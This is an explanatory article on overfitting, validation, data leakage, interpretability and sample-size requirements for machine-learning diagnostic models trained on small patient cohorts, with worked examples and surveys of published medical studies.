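# Interpretable models and overfitting in machine-learning diagnosis

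## How diagnostic models are trained, tested and explained

Machine-learning diagnosis uses computer models to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, based on data such as a scan, a blood test, a voice recording or a row in a hospital record. Early medical programs such as MYCIN, built in the 1970s for infectious diseases, applied if-then rules that people had written by hand. No hospital ever used MYCIN in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Diagnostics* (Bartusik-Aebisher, Raj and Aebisher, 2026) traces the later shift to models that derive their own rules from past cases. In the first year of the covid-19 pandemic alone, researchers produced at least 731 studies of models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting checklist for such work.

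Researchers often train diagnostic models on a few dozen or a few hundred people. Medical papers commonly argue that such models need guards against overfitting, which means learning chance features of the training patients and then doing worse on new ones. Many models also give an answer without showing why, so papers often argue that a model used on patients should be interpretable, meaning that a person can read and check it.

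### Fitting a model to 80 patients

A hypothetical memory clinic has recorded 80 people speaking, 40 with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) and 40 without. Software has turned each person's speech into 500 measurements, such as the length of pauses or the range of vocabulary. The 80 people are the cohort, the group whose data a study uses. Doctors' diagnoses of each person serve as labels.

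Most diagnostic models come from supervised learning: a computer adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, multiplies each measurement $x$ by a weight $b$, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{500}x_{500})}}$$

Training begins with arbitrary weights. The computer compares each person's predicted risk with the label, adjusts the weights so that risks rise for the sick and fall for the healthy, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. A neural network combines many such weighted sums in layers and can have thousands or millions of weights, but it is trained in the same basic way.

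With 500 weights and 80 patients, the model overfits. Requiring a weighted total of +1 for every sick person and −1 for every healthy one gives 80 equations in 500 unknown weights. Unless the data contain an unlikely coincidence, such as two patients with identical measurements, these equations have infinitely many solutions, even if somebody has shuffled the diagnoses at random. The model can therefore sort its own 80 patients perfectly whether or not speech has anything to do with cognition. *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (James, 2023) describes the same problem in ordinary linear regression, where the model has zero error on the training data but typically performs very poorly on new data.

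The trouble starts well before the measurements outnumber the patients. In the 1960s Thomas Cover worked out the chance that a linear rule can perfectly separate $n$ cases with coin-flip labels, given $m$ measurements of each:

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

For 80 patients the formula gives about 1% with 30 measurements, exactly 50% with 40, and about 99% with 50. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives the general result that a linear rule can separate, on average, up to twice as many randomly labelled cases as there are measurements. Real diagnoses aren't random, which makes separation easier. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) proved that for logistic regression on normally distributed measurements, the threshold, meaning the number of measurements per patient at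 which separation becomes likely, drops further as the link between measurements and labels grows stronger. It also drops when one group is much larger than the other, to roughly one measurement for every four patients when 90% share a label. Past the threshold no best set of weights exists, because the fit keeps improving as the weights grow without limit and the predicted risks approach 0 and 1.

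Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021), in *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, describe the difficulty as one of gaps in the data. If every measurement could only be high or low, seven measurements would allow 128 combinations, more than the clinic has patients, and each additional measurement would double the number. With more measurements, most combinations would have no patient, so two models that agree on all 80 people may disagree about the next one.

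### Training, tuning and test sets

A perfect score on the training patients means nothing here, so the clinic has to hold some patients back. Suppose it puts 40 in a training set, 20 in a tuning set and 20 in a test set, with half of each set sick. It uses the training set to fit the weights and the tuning set to choose other settings, such as how heavily to penalise large weights or how many of the 500 measurements to keep. It uses the test set only once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new patients. Collins and colleagues insist that no participant appear both in the data used for the final evaluation and in the data used for training or tuning. They also warn that some papers use "validation data" to mean the tuning set and others use it to mean the test set, which has confused many readers.

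Suppose the clinic's model flags anyone with a risk of 50% or more. Of the 10 sick people in the test set it flags 8, so its sensitivity, the share of sick people it catches, is 80%. Of the 10 healthy people it clears 7, so its specificity is 70%. Both figures depend on the threshold, and choosing it is a medical decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a 10% threshold for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly.

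The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The clinic's test set has 10 sick and 10 healthy people, which makes 100 pairs of one sick and one healthy person. If the model gives the sick person the higher risk in 82 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.82.

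Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The model flagged 11 people, of whom 8 (73%) were sick, and cleared 9, of whom 2 (22%) were sick. If its predicted risks averaged 90% for the first group and 8% for the second, they would be too extreme at both ends, as expected when a model's weights have grown too large. The AUROC does not measure this, because it depends only on how patients are ranked. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no patient's predicted risk would then exceed 1%. They also argue that no AUROC is high enough to guarantee that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on the harm each kind of error does.

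Half of the clinic's cohort has the condition, which is convenient for training, but the proportion would be lower in almost any waiting room. If 50 of 1,000 people had the condition, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 285, so only about one in eight flagged people would have it.

### Cross-validation, leakage and validation

With only twenty test patients, one more missed case would lower the sensitivity by ten points. Cross-validation makes better use of the cohort. The clinic splits its 80 people into, say, five folds of 16, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and rotates until every person has been tested once. In nested cross-validation, the clinic does all tuning and selection of measurements in an inner loop within the 64 training patients, so the outer fold stays unseen. *External validation of a multimodality deep-learning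 normal tissue complication probability model*, a radiotherapy study, used this design with five folds.

All of this fails if there is data leakage, which means that information about the test patients, or about the diagnosis itself, reaches the model when it should not. The clinic would cause leakage if it used all 80 people to choose the 20 most informative measurements before splitting them into training and test groups.

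Cross-validation and held-out test sets are both forms of internal validation, which tests a model on held-out patients from the same source as its training data. External validation tests it on patients from another hospital, region or period. ADNEX was built on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.91. The invented clinic has not validated its model externally. If the model had partly learned the sound of the clinic's microphones, five-fold cross-validation on the clinic's own recordings would not reveal this.

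### Why the cohorts are small

Published studies can have more measurements than patients. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that took 2,874 measurements from the CT scans of 388 patients with salivary gland tumours, and another that took 96 from the MRI scans of 53 patients with rectal cancer. The imbalance is greater in psychosis research. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion*, a systematic review, covers machine-learning studies of between 19 and 274 people at very high risk of psychosis. Measurements often outnumbered people by more than 100 to 1. Reported accuracies ranged from 80% to 91%, and only one study had an external cohort.

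Training data are scarce for rare diseases because there are few cases, and for common diseases often because few cases are labelled. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, note that qualified physicians have to do the labelling, that each case costs far more to label than in other fields, and that physicians often disagree with one another. *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification*, a study of Spanish paediatric reports, ruled out crowdsourcing because the labelling needed specialists. Its researchers also had to reach detailed agreements with hospitals before the hospitals would release any text.

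Hospitals also cannot easily pool their data, because privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union restrict sharing between institutions. The GDPR puts health data in a special category that needs an explicit legal basis. *Microaneurysm segmentation under out-of-domain generalization*, a study of retinal images, notes that it is often unfeasible to ask every patient in a large historical collection for consent. According to *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI*, privacy and consent are the main barriers to sharing scans, and any single hospital sees too few patients for training.

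A dataset can also look much larger than it is. Berisha and colleagues report that clinical speech datasets often contain a few minutes of speech from each of tens or hundreds of people, although the equipment samples the voice thousands of times a second. If the memory clinic had each person read ten sentences, it would have 800 recordings but still only 80 patients. Ten recordings of one person provide a lot of information about that person's voice but very little about how the illness varies from person to person.

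### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read and check. For example, the clinic could keep three measurements and add up points for each, as doctors do with existing bedside scores. An opaque model, or "black box", is one a person cannot follow from input to output, such as a deep network over all 500 measurements. The best-known account of the distinction is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), though she doubts that one definition of interpretability can serve every field. For tables of data, she suggests sparsity as a useful measure, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A model's type alone therefore doesn't determine whether it is interpretable. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes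 logistic regression as interpretable, but hardly anyone could take in the clinic's version with its 500 weights.

The alternative is to keep the opaque model and use a second method to explain its output after training, which is called post hoc explanation. The usual tools for tabular data are SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between a patient's risk and the average risk and divides it among the patient's measurements. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%, and SHAP might attribute +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication. LIME alters the patient's values slightly, records how the output changes and fits a small readable model to those changes. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the regions said to have driven the output.

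Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it. An explanation may also reproduce the model's output but give the wrong reasons for it. For example, if older people both pause longer and have older-sounding voices, a post hoc method could attribute the output to the pauses when the network had relied on the sound of age. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that these methods can mislead, and advise using a simple, readable model wherever one will do. They defend the methods on the grounds that every technology has failure modes that users can learn, and that an input in hospital records, such as a glucose value, has a clear meaning a doctor can weigh. This defence is weaker for scans, because pixels have no such meaning.

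A common argument for requiring interpretable models or explanations is that clinicians need to understand why a model reached its conclusion before they will trust it, as *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* states. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) adds that an opaque model may rest on spurious correlations that nobody notices until it fails in practice, whereas a person can check a readable model against medical knowledge.

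That argument links interpretability to overfitting only loosely. Suppose all 500 of the clinic's measurements were independent noise. The best of them would still, by luck, typically reach an AUROC of about 0.7 on the 80 people whose data the clinic used to choose it. The resulting model might be a single rule, "long pauses mean higher risk". Any doctor could understand it and most would find it plausible, but it would do no better than chance on new patients. Checking it against medical knowledge would have exposed an absurd rule but not this one. Berisha and colleagues list logistic regression and decision trees, both readable models, among the methods most sensitive to an excess of measurements.

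A deep network trained on a very large collection of scans could stay accurate and well calibrated across many hospitals even if no one could explain how it works. For this reason, Cinà and colleagues treat thorough evaluation and explainability as separate questions. They consider evaluation the default, while the need for an explanation depends on the use. They suggest that a tool that speeds up image reconstruction may not need an explanation, but one that predicts complications might, so that doctors can judge the reasons behind the risk.

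## Theory and simulation: why small cohorts give scores that are too high

A small cohort can push a model's score up in several ways. The few test patients may happen to be easy to diagnose. The developers may have tried many models and kept the one that scored best. Or a flexible model may have memorised patients who later count towards its score. Researchers can calculate the size of some of these effects. For the rest, they run simulations with invented patients, so they know the right answer in advance.

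### Sampling error

When a model with true accuracy $p$ meets a test set of $n$ patients, its measured accuracy varies from one set to the next with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 36 of 40 test patients right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or 4.7 percentage points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either side, runs from 81% to 99%. This formula is crude for small groups and high accuracies, and Wilson's interval, a common correction, gives 77% to 96%. With 400 patients, the plain formula gives 87% to 93%. The memory clinic's model got 15 of its 20 test patients right, so its accuracy could be between 56% and 94%. Its sensitivity is even less certain, because only the sick patients count. The model identified 8 of 10, for which the formula gives an impossible upper limit of 105% because ten patients are too few for it.

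This kind of luck lowers some scores and raises others, so it raises the average only when researchers leave out the low ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has about an 11% chance of scoring 80% or more on 40 patients, and less than one chance in 100,000 of doing so on 400. If researchers publish only scores of 80% or more, every published 40-patient study of this model will overstate its accuracy, and almost no 400-patient studies of it will be published.

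### Choosing the best of many attempts

A single team can do the same filtering before publication by testing many classifiers and keeping the best. Suppose 20 classifiers each diagnose 40 patients, half of them sick, by coin flip. Each classifier is right half the time on average, with a standard error of 7.9 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best classifier scores about 50 + 1.87 × 7.9, or 65%. With 400 patients, the standard error is 2.5 points and the best classifier scores about 55%.

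| Coin-flipping classifiers tried | Best score, 40 patients | Best score, 80 patients | Best score, 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | 70% | 64% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 68% | 58% |

Researchers can easily try many models without meaning to cheat. Combining three algorithms, five ways of choosing measurements and ten settings gives 150 models. Because these models use the same measurements on the same patients, they resemble one another, so picking the best of them inflates the score less than picking the best of 150 independent coin-flippers would. On a test set that had no part in the choice, the winning coin-flipper would score 50% on average.

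### Flexibility relative to the cohort

The clinic's 500 weights could fit 80 patients perfectly even with shuffled diagnoses. For ordinary linear regression, theory also gives the typical gap between old and new patients. Let $\sigma^2$ be the squared error that even the correct model would make. If the true relationship is linear and the measurements follow a normal distribution, a model with $P$ weights fitted to $n$ patients has an average squared error of

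$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{P}{n}\right) \text{ on the training patients and } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{P}{n-P-1}\right) \text{ on new ones.}$$

With 8 weights and 80 patients, the training error is 10% below $\sigma^2$ and the error on new patients is 11% above it. With 40 weights and the same 80 patients, the training error is half of $\sigma^2$ and the error on new patients is twice $\sigma^2$, a fourfold difference. With 40 weights and 800 patients, both errors are within about 5% of $\sigma^2$. The ratio of weights to patients therefore matters much more than either number alone.

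Overfitting lowers a model's score on new patients, so a score can be inflated only if data from the test patients influenced the model. Any such influence inflates a flexible model's score more than a simple model's.

### Simulated patients with nothing to find

In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) simulated cohorts of 20 to 1,000 patients, gave each patient 50 random measurements and labelled half the patients sick. The labels were unrelated to the measurements, so an unbiased test should give an accuracy of 50%.

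The team built models in two ways. The first repeatedly dropped the least useful measurement, then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between two groups, on the measurements that remained. The second picked the ten measurements whose averages differed most between sick and healthy people and used them in a logistic regression. The team ran both methods through five validation schemes, 50 times at each cohort size. The schemes differed in which steps of model-building could use the test patients' data.

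| Validation scheme | Steps that used the test patients | Accuracy on pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test set | None | About 50% at all sizes |
| Nested cross-validation | None | About 50% at all sizes |
| Partly nested | Tuning of settings | Close to 50%; significantly above it at 56% of cohort sizes for the support vector machine and 2% for logistic regression |
| Partly nested | Selection of measurements | Significantly above 50% at every size |
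| "K-fold" | Selection and tuning | Well above 50%, most of all in small cohorts, and still too high at 1,000 |

In the scheme labelled "K-fold", the team selected measurements and tuned settings on all the patients before splitting them into ten folds to refit and score the model. Cross-validating a model that involves no selection or tuning doesn't have this flaw, so the experiment is evidence against this kind of data leakage more than against cross-validation itself.

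A smaller demonstration in the same paper used ten invented patients with two random measurements each. Over 1,000 repeats, a support vector machine trained on all ten patients classified two of them correctly about 81% of the time. When trained on only the other eight, it classified the same two correctly 50% of the time.

With the cohort fixed at 100, the bias of the K-fold scheme grew as the team added candidate measurements. Tuning over a finer grid of settings increased the bias for the support vector machine but not for logistic regression, which is less flexible. Vabalas and colleagues warn that tuning could matter more in pipelines that rely less on selection. Their pipeline cut 50 measurements to about ten, and many brain-scan studies discard far more.

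They also ran a version in which ten of the 50 measurements differed between the groups by half a standard deviation. No rule can exceed about 79% accuracy on such data. Accuracy under nested cross-validation and on the separate test set rose as the cohort grew, levelling off at about 77% with 700 patients. The K-fold scheme frequently reported 100% for cohorts under 60. Its bias was smaller here than on pure noise, so the error is largest when a disease has the least effect on the data.

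Combrisson and Jerbi had earlier found that cross-validated scores on noise exceeded 50% in small samples, which they attributed to small samples approximating randomness poorly. Vabalas and colleagues reject that explanation because their nested scores averaged 50% even with tiny cohorts. They are right about the average, but a single nested score from 40 patients can still reach 60% by luck. A team that runs nested cross-validation on 20 different pipelines and reports only the best score reintroduces selection bias.

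### How many patients a regression model needs

Honest testing exposes a bad model without making it any better. For that the cohort has to be large enough at the start, and statisticians have worked out a minimum for regression models. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, give a procedure with several checks, of which the one aimed at overfitting is

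$$n = \frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1-\dfrac{R^2}{S}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients. $P$ is the number of candidate parameters, meaning every weight the developers consider, including those dropped from the final model. A tumour grade with three levels counts as two parameters. $S$ is the shrinkage factor, the number that undoes the overfitting when the fitted weights are multiplied by it. A value of 0.9 means the weights are about 10% too large, and Riley and colleagues recommend aiming for at least 0.9. $R^2$ is the Cox–Snell version of the statistic, which compares the model's fit with that of a model giving everybody the average risk. For a yes-or-no diagnosis its maximum is below 1, at 0.75 when half the patients are sick and 0.33 when one in twenty is.

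The formula comes from a standard approximation, $S \approx 1 - P/LR$, where $LR$ (the likelihood-ratio statistic) measures how much better the model fits its own training data than predicting the same risk for everyone. $LR$ equals $-n\ln(1-R^2_{\text{train}})$, and the training $R^2$ overstates the true one by a factor of about $1/S$. Substituting both into the approximation and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

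With 20 candidate parameters, an expected $R^2$ of 0.1 and a target $S$ of 0.9, $R^2/S$ is 0.111. The logarithm of 1 − 0.111 is −0.1178, and multiplying it by −0.1 gives 0.01178. Dividing 20 by 0.01178 gives about 1,700 patients (Riley and colleagues give 1,698). If 30% of them have the disease, that is about 25 cases per parameter, well over the traditional rule of ten. The traditional rule can also set the sample size too high. For a model of pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder affecting 5% of women, with 30 parameters and an $R^2$ of 0.05, the procedure requires 5,249 women, or fewer than nine cases per parameter.

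If the memory clinic expects a fairly strong model, with an $R^2$ of 0.2, it needs about 40 patients per parameter, or 20,000 for its 500 measurements. Its 80 patients would support two parameters. Another of the checks requires the overall share of sick people to be estimated to within five percentage points. When the true share is a half, this would take 385 patients even for a model with no measurements. That figure comes from solving the standard-error formula for the sample size.

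Developers with too few patients usually penalize large weights, which helps on average. But Riley and colleagues point out that the strength of the penalty must be estimated from the same small dataset, and the estimate tends to be too weak when a model looks excellent by chance. They also advise against setting aside a test set in a small study, since that leaves even fewer patients to learn from, and prefer resampling. Vabalas and colleagues correctly found that a separate test set gives unbiased scores. This is consistent with Riley and colleagues' advice, because a model with an unbiased score can still be worse than one trained on the held-out patients as well.

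Some developers now check their cohorts against the formula. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on coronary artery disease, counted 32 parameters, needed 1,756 patients and had 2,067. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk*, on complications of pregnancy, counted 118 parameters and needed 12,196 deliveries. *Integration of digital physicalomics and dual-fluid metabolomics flux ratios*, on early diabetic kidney disease, got the calculation wrong. It entered 15 candidates, an $R^2$ of 0.25 and an $S$ of 0.9, and reported a minimum of 255 patients, but those inputs give 461, more than the 282 patients it had.

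The weakness of this calculation is that developers have to guess $R^2$ before they have a model. With 20 parameters, a guess of 0.05 gives a required sample size of 3,500 patients, and a guess of 0.2 gives 800. Riley and colleagues recommend guessing low.

### Why flexible models probably need more

Flexible models need more patients mostly because they have more parameters. Twenty measurements form 190 pairs, so a model that allows for an interaction between every pair has 210 parameters to estimate. At the same $R^2$, the formula then gives a required sample of nearly 18,000 patients instead of 1,700. If the interactions add real information, $R^2$ rises and fewer patients are needed, but nobody knows beforehand whether they do. Riley and colleagues cite simulations in which machine-learning methods needed more than ten times as many sick patients per predictor as logistic regression.

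Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, tested this on two sets of British cardiac records, using models made of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines the votes of many separate trees, while boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the last. The team fitted a model to the real records, treated its predictions as the patients' true risks and generated new outcomes from them. They could then measure how far each newly trained model's predictions were from those risks.

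For the first dataset, on deaths after heart attacks and related emergencies, a companion formula for regression gave 1,182 patients as the number needed to keep the average error in predicted risk to 2 percentage points. When a logistic regression had generated the outcomes, which favours logistic regression, the average error with that many patients was 1.6 points for logistic regression, 2.8 for boosting and 3.6 for a random forest. When a boosted model had generated the outcomes, boosting needed about 2,000 patients to reach the target, and in general it needed two to three times the recommended number. Random forests missed the target even with twelve times the recommended number. Part of the reason may be how the software turned votes into risks. Only 6% of patients died, so often no tree voted for death and the forest gave a risk of exactly zero.

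*Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The researchers, at the CHEO Research Institute in Ottawa, built a sample size calculator for random forests and two kinds of boosting. They took 13 health datasets, most with more than half a million records, trained a model on each and recorded its AUROC. They then trained 2,300 more models per dataset on samples of increasing size, starting at about 58 records. For each size they recorded how often the AUROC reached a chosen fraction of the full-data value, usually 85%, which gave a curve of certainty against sample size. A further model predicts this curve for a new study from how rare the disease is, how many parameters the table has and how evenly the values of each measurement are spread.

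The team tested the calculator by leaving out one dataset at a time and predicting the sample size it needed from the other twelve. For LightGBM boosting, with an 85% target and 80% certainty, the median error was 16.5%, but the middle half of the errors ran from 63% too low to 223% too high. The regression formula's estimates were too high by a median of about 4,300%. For Canadian covid records, 670 patients were enough, while the calculator estimated 450 and the formula 19,168. For a Canadian health survey, 100 people were enough, while the calculator estimated 855 and the formula 3,667. Mitsakakis and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the regression formula as a minimum for these models.

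That conclusion goes too far, because the two methods have different aims. If the full data give an AUROC of 0.80, the calculator's target is 0.68. Guessing scores 0.5, so the target gives up 40% of the model's advantage over chance. If the full data gave only 0.58, the target would be 0.49, worse than guessing. The calculator also ignores calibration, which the regression formula protects. CHEO Research Institute's *How much data is enough?* (2026), which announced the calculator, describes the target as "an acceptable level of performance", but a doctor reading off individual risks might disagree. A few hundred patients may well be enough for a boosted model to rank people roughly but far too few for it to estimate any one person's risk reliably. The calculator does not cover scans or genetic data, which are left to later work, so it doesn't help with cohorts where measurements outnumber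 patients a hundred to one.

### One patient, a thousand models

An AUROC or a calibration curve averages over patients, but a patient cares about their own predicted risk, which depends on who happened to be in the training cohort. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated a disease that half the population has, with one measurement that predicts it and ten that are noise. They drew 100 patients, fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that can drop useless measurements, and repeated this 1,000 times with fresh patients. They then used all 1,000 models to score the same people.

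For one person whose true risk was 50%, the estimates from a thousand models ranged from 14% to 85%. A typical pair of models would disagree by less, but a developer has only one model and can't tell from its output where in that range it falls. The average estimated risk across the whole population varied less, falling between 42% and 58% for 95% of the models, and training on 5,000 patients narrowed that to between 49% and 51%. The penalty lowered the average error compared with keeping all eleven measurements, but the size of the error varied more from sample to sample.

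In practice, developers can't draw a thousand new cohorts, so Riley and Collins recommend the bootstrap as a substitute. The clinic would draw 80 patients at random from its own 80, putting each one back after drawing, so some would appear more than once and about 29 not at all. It would then rebuild the model from scratch, including any selection and tuning, and predict the risk of each original patient. After doing this perhaps 1,000 times, it could plot each patient's bootstrap risks against the original prediction. Riley and Collins call the average gap between the two the instability index.

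Predictions for individual patients can be very uncertain even when the cohort is large. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) expresses the uncertainty of one prediction as the number of similar patients whose average outcome would be equally uncertain. If a patient's predicted risk is 30% and the effective sample size is 25, the standard-error formula gives a 95% interval from 12% to 48%, whatever the size of the cohort. In the paper's clinical data, models with similar overall performance differed substantially in the risks and effective sample sizes they gave individual patients.

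Bagging, which averages the predictions of many bootstrap models, makes predictions more stable but replaces one readable equation with hundreds. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) tries to achieve this stability in a single model by adding a bootstrap-based penalty during training, arguing that clinicians need consistent explanations as well as reliable predictions. Small cohorts also make readable models unstable in another way, because the measurements selected can change from sample to sample. Two samples from the same clinic might yield equally plausible equations that use different measurements.

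Vabalas and colleagues examined 55 published studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Reported accuracy fell as cohorts grew, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of cohort size. Their noise experiments show that selecting measurements using all the patients, including the test patients, would be enough to produce this decline. Valid tests on small cohorts would also produce it if poor results went unreported. Simulations cannot establish which of these happened in the 55 studies, or how often, because their designers decide how the simulated researchers behave. Answering that requires examining what the real researchers did.

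## Surveys of published studies: how common the problem is

Published accuracy also falls as cohorts grow for conditions other than autism. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) plotted results from an earlier survey of brain-scan classifiers and found the same decline for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. Published accuracy also declines with larger cohorts for models that detect Alzheimer's from speech. Learning theory predicts the reverse, because a method that learns from more patients should do better on new ones, or at least no worse.

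In Scientific American's *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped*, Visar Berisha and Julie Liss attribute the decline to data leakage and unreported poor scores, the two causes already suggested for the autism studies. Small studies could also score higher because their patients are easier to diagnose. One hospital can recruit 40 clear-cut cases and 40 healthy volunteers, while a study of 1,000 people often has to pool several hospitals and scanners and include milder cases. The small study's high score would then be accurate for its own patients but misleading about others.

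### Working backwards from published scores

Saidi and colleagues tried to recover the accuracy that honest testing would have given. They start with a learning curve for a whole field of research:

$$\text{accuracy}(n)=A+\alpha n^{\beta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $A$ is the ceiling that average accuracy approaches as cohorts grow. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative, so the second term lowers accuracy, but by less as $n$ rises.

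They add $\zeta/\sqrt{n}$ to this for overfitting to the test patients. The square root comes from theoretical work showing that testing $t$ times on the same $n$ patients can inflate a score by roughly $\sqrt{t/n}$, so quadrupling the cohort halves the inflation. They also add the usual random sampling error, with a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt{n}$.

The last ingredient is publication bias. In the model, a team publishes only if its score exceeds a threshold $\gamma_n$, which is lower for larger cohorts because authors and journals accept a modest score more readily from a big study. The average published accuracy is then

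$$A+\alpha n^{\beta}+\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt n}+\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}$$

where $z$ is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the average score of all teams. $\phi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at that point, and $1-\Phi(z)$ is the share of teams that clear the threshold. The whole last term is the amount by which the average rises when the low scores disappear.

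For one simulated field, Saidi and colleagues set $A$ = 0.78, $\alpha$ = −1.24, $\beta$ = −0.76, $\zeta$ = 0.45 and $c$ = 0.50. The table shows the results of their formula for those values, with thresholds made up for illustration.

| | 50 patients | 200 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average accuracy | 72% | 76% | 77% |
| Average after overfitting to the test patients | 78% | 79% | 79% |
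| Publication threshold | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Share of teams that publish | 39% | 61% | 99% |
| Average published accuracy | 85% | 81% | 79% |

In the first simulated field, true accuracy rises with cohort size while published accuracy falls. Overfitting roughly offsets the lower true accuracy of small cohorts, so the average before filtering is 78% or 79% at every size. The decline appears only after the publication threshold filters the results. In a second simulated field with more overfitting, the average drops from 79% at 50 patients to 76% at 1,000 even before filtering.

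Nobody knows these values for real papers, so Saidi and colleagues search for the set that best reproduces the average and spread of reported accuracies at each cohort size. They use the lowest accuracy reported at neighbouring sizes in place of the threshold. They tested the method on 20 simulated teams that selected measurements using all the patients, split the data 70/30 only afterwards, and reported only the scores above a hidden threshold. The recovered learning curve closely matched the true one.

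The method has trouble separating learning from overfitting when $\beta$ is close to −0.5, because the penalty for small cohorts and the overfitting bonus then vary with cohort size in the same way, and only their sum can be estimated from published scores. The method can still estimate the ceiling, because both terms vanish in very large cohorts, but it cannot reliably estimate what an 80-patient study really achieves. Simulations can avoid this problem by including a hundred teams at every cohort size, far more than most real fields have. Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory gives little guidance on how many published results the method needs.

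### Estimated ceilings and later large studies

Saidi and colleagues then compared their estimated ceilings for brain-scan diagnosis with the accuracy of large studies published after the survey.

| Patients versus healthy people | Estimated ceiling (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study | Size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
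| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two large studies fall inside the intervals, but this is a weak test because the intervals are 11 or 12 points wide. Both studies beat the central estimate, which is possible because the ceiling describes the average model in a field, and a good model can exceed it. The Alzheimer's study is also smaller than its 85,721 scans suggest. Its team used those scans to train a network to tell men's brains from women's, then retrained it to recognise Alzheimer's on about 6,900 scans.

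The autism result is the most informative of the three. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's model has room for improvement. They may be right, but the correction may also have left some of the inflation in. It assumes that inflation fades as cohorts grow, and inflation from some kinds of leakage doesn't. If a hospital record already lists the drug prescribed for a disease, a model that "diagnoses" the disease from that record will score too high with 100 patients or 100,000. The corrected estimate of the best achievable accuracy would then be too high as well. With only one large study per disease, it is unclear which explanation is right.

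The method is still useful for reading a field's literature, though its exact ceilings are less reliable. Many Alzheimer's papers report scores above the upper confidence band of the corrected curve, which is a good reason to doubt those results until someone replicates them.

### Cohorts smaller than the minimum

Other surveys compare cohorts with the minimum sample size for a regression model. In *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025) found 36 cancer studies published in December 2022 that used machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome, 19 of them diagnostic. Only one justified its sample size. The researchers could calculate the minimum for 17 studies, because the others left out necessary information, and five of the 17 met it. The median study had 302 too few patients with the outcome, and the studies ranged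 from a shortfall of 2,298 such patients to a surplus of 21,331.

The true shortfall is probably larger. Tsegaye and colleagues had to put each paper's reported performance into the formula, and inflated performance lowers the calculated sample size. They also excluded studies that used only scans, genes or laboratory measurements, which tend to have the most measurements per patient. Most of the remaining studies used random forests, which generally need more patients than regression does.

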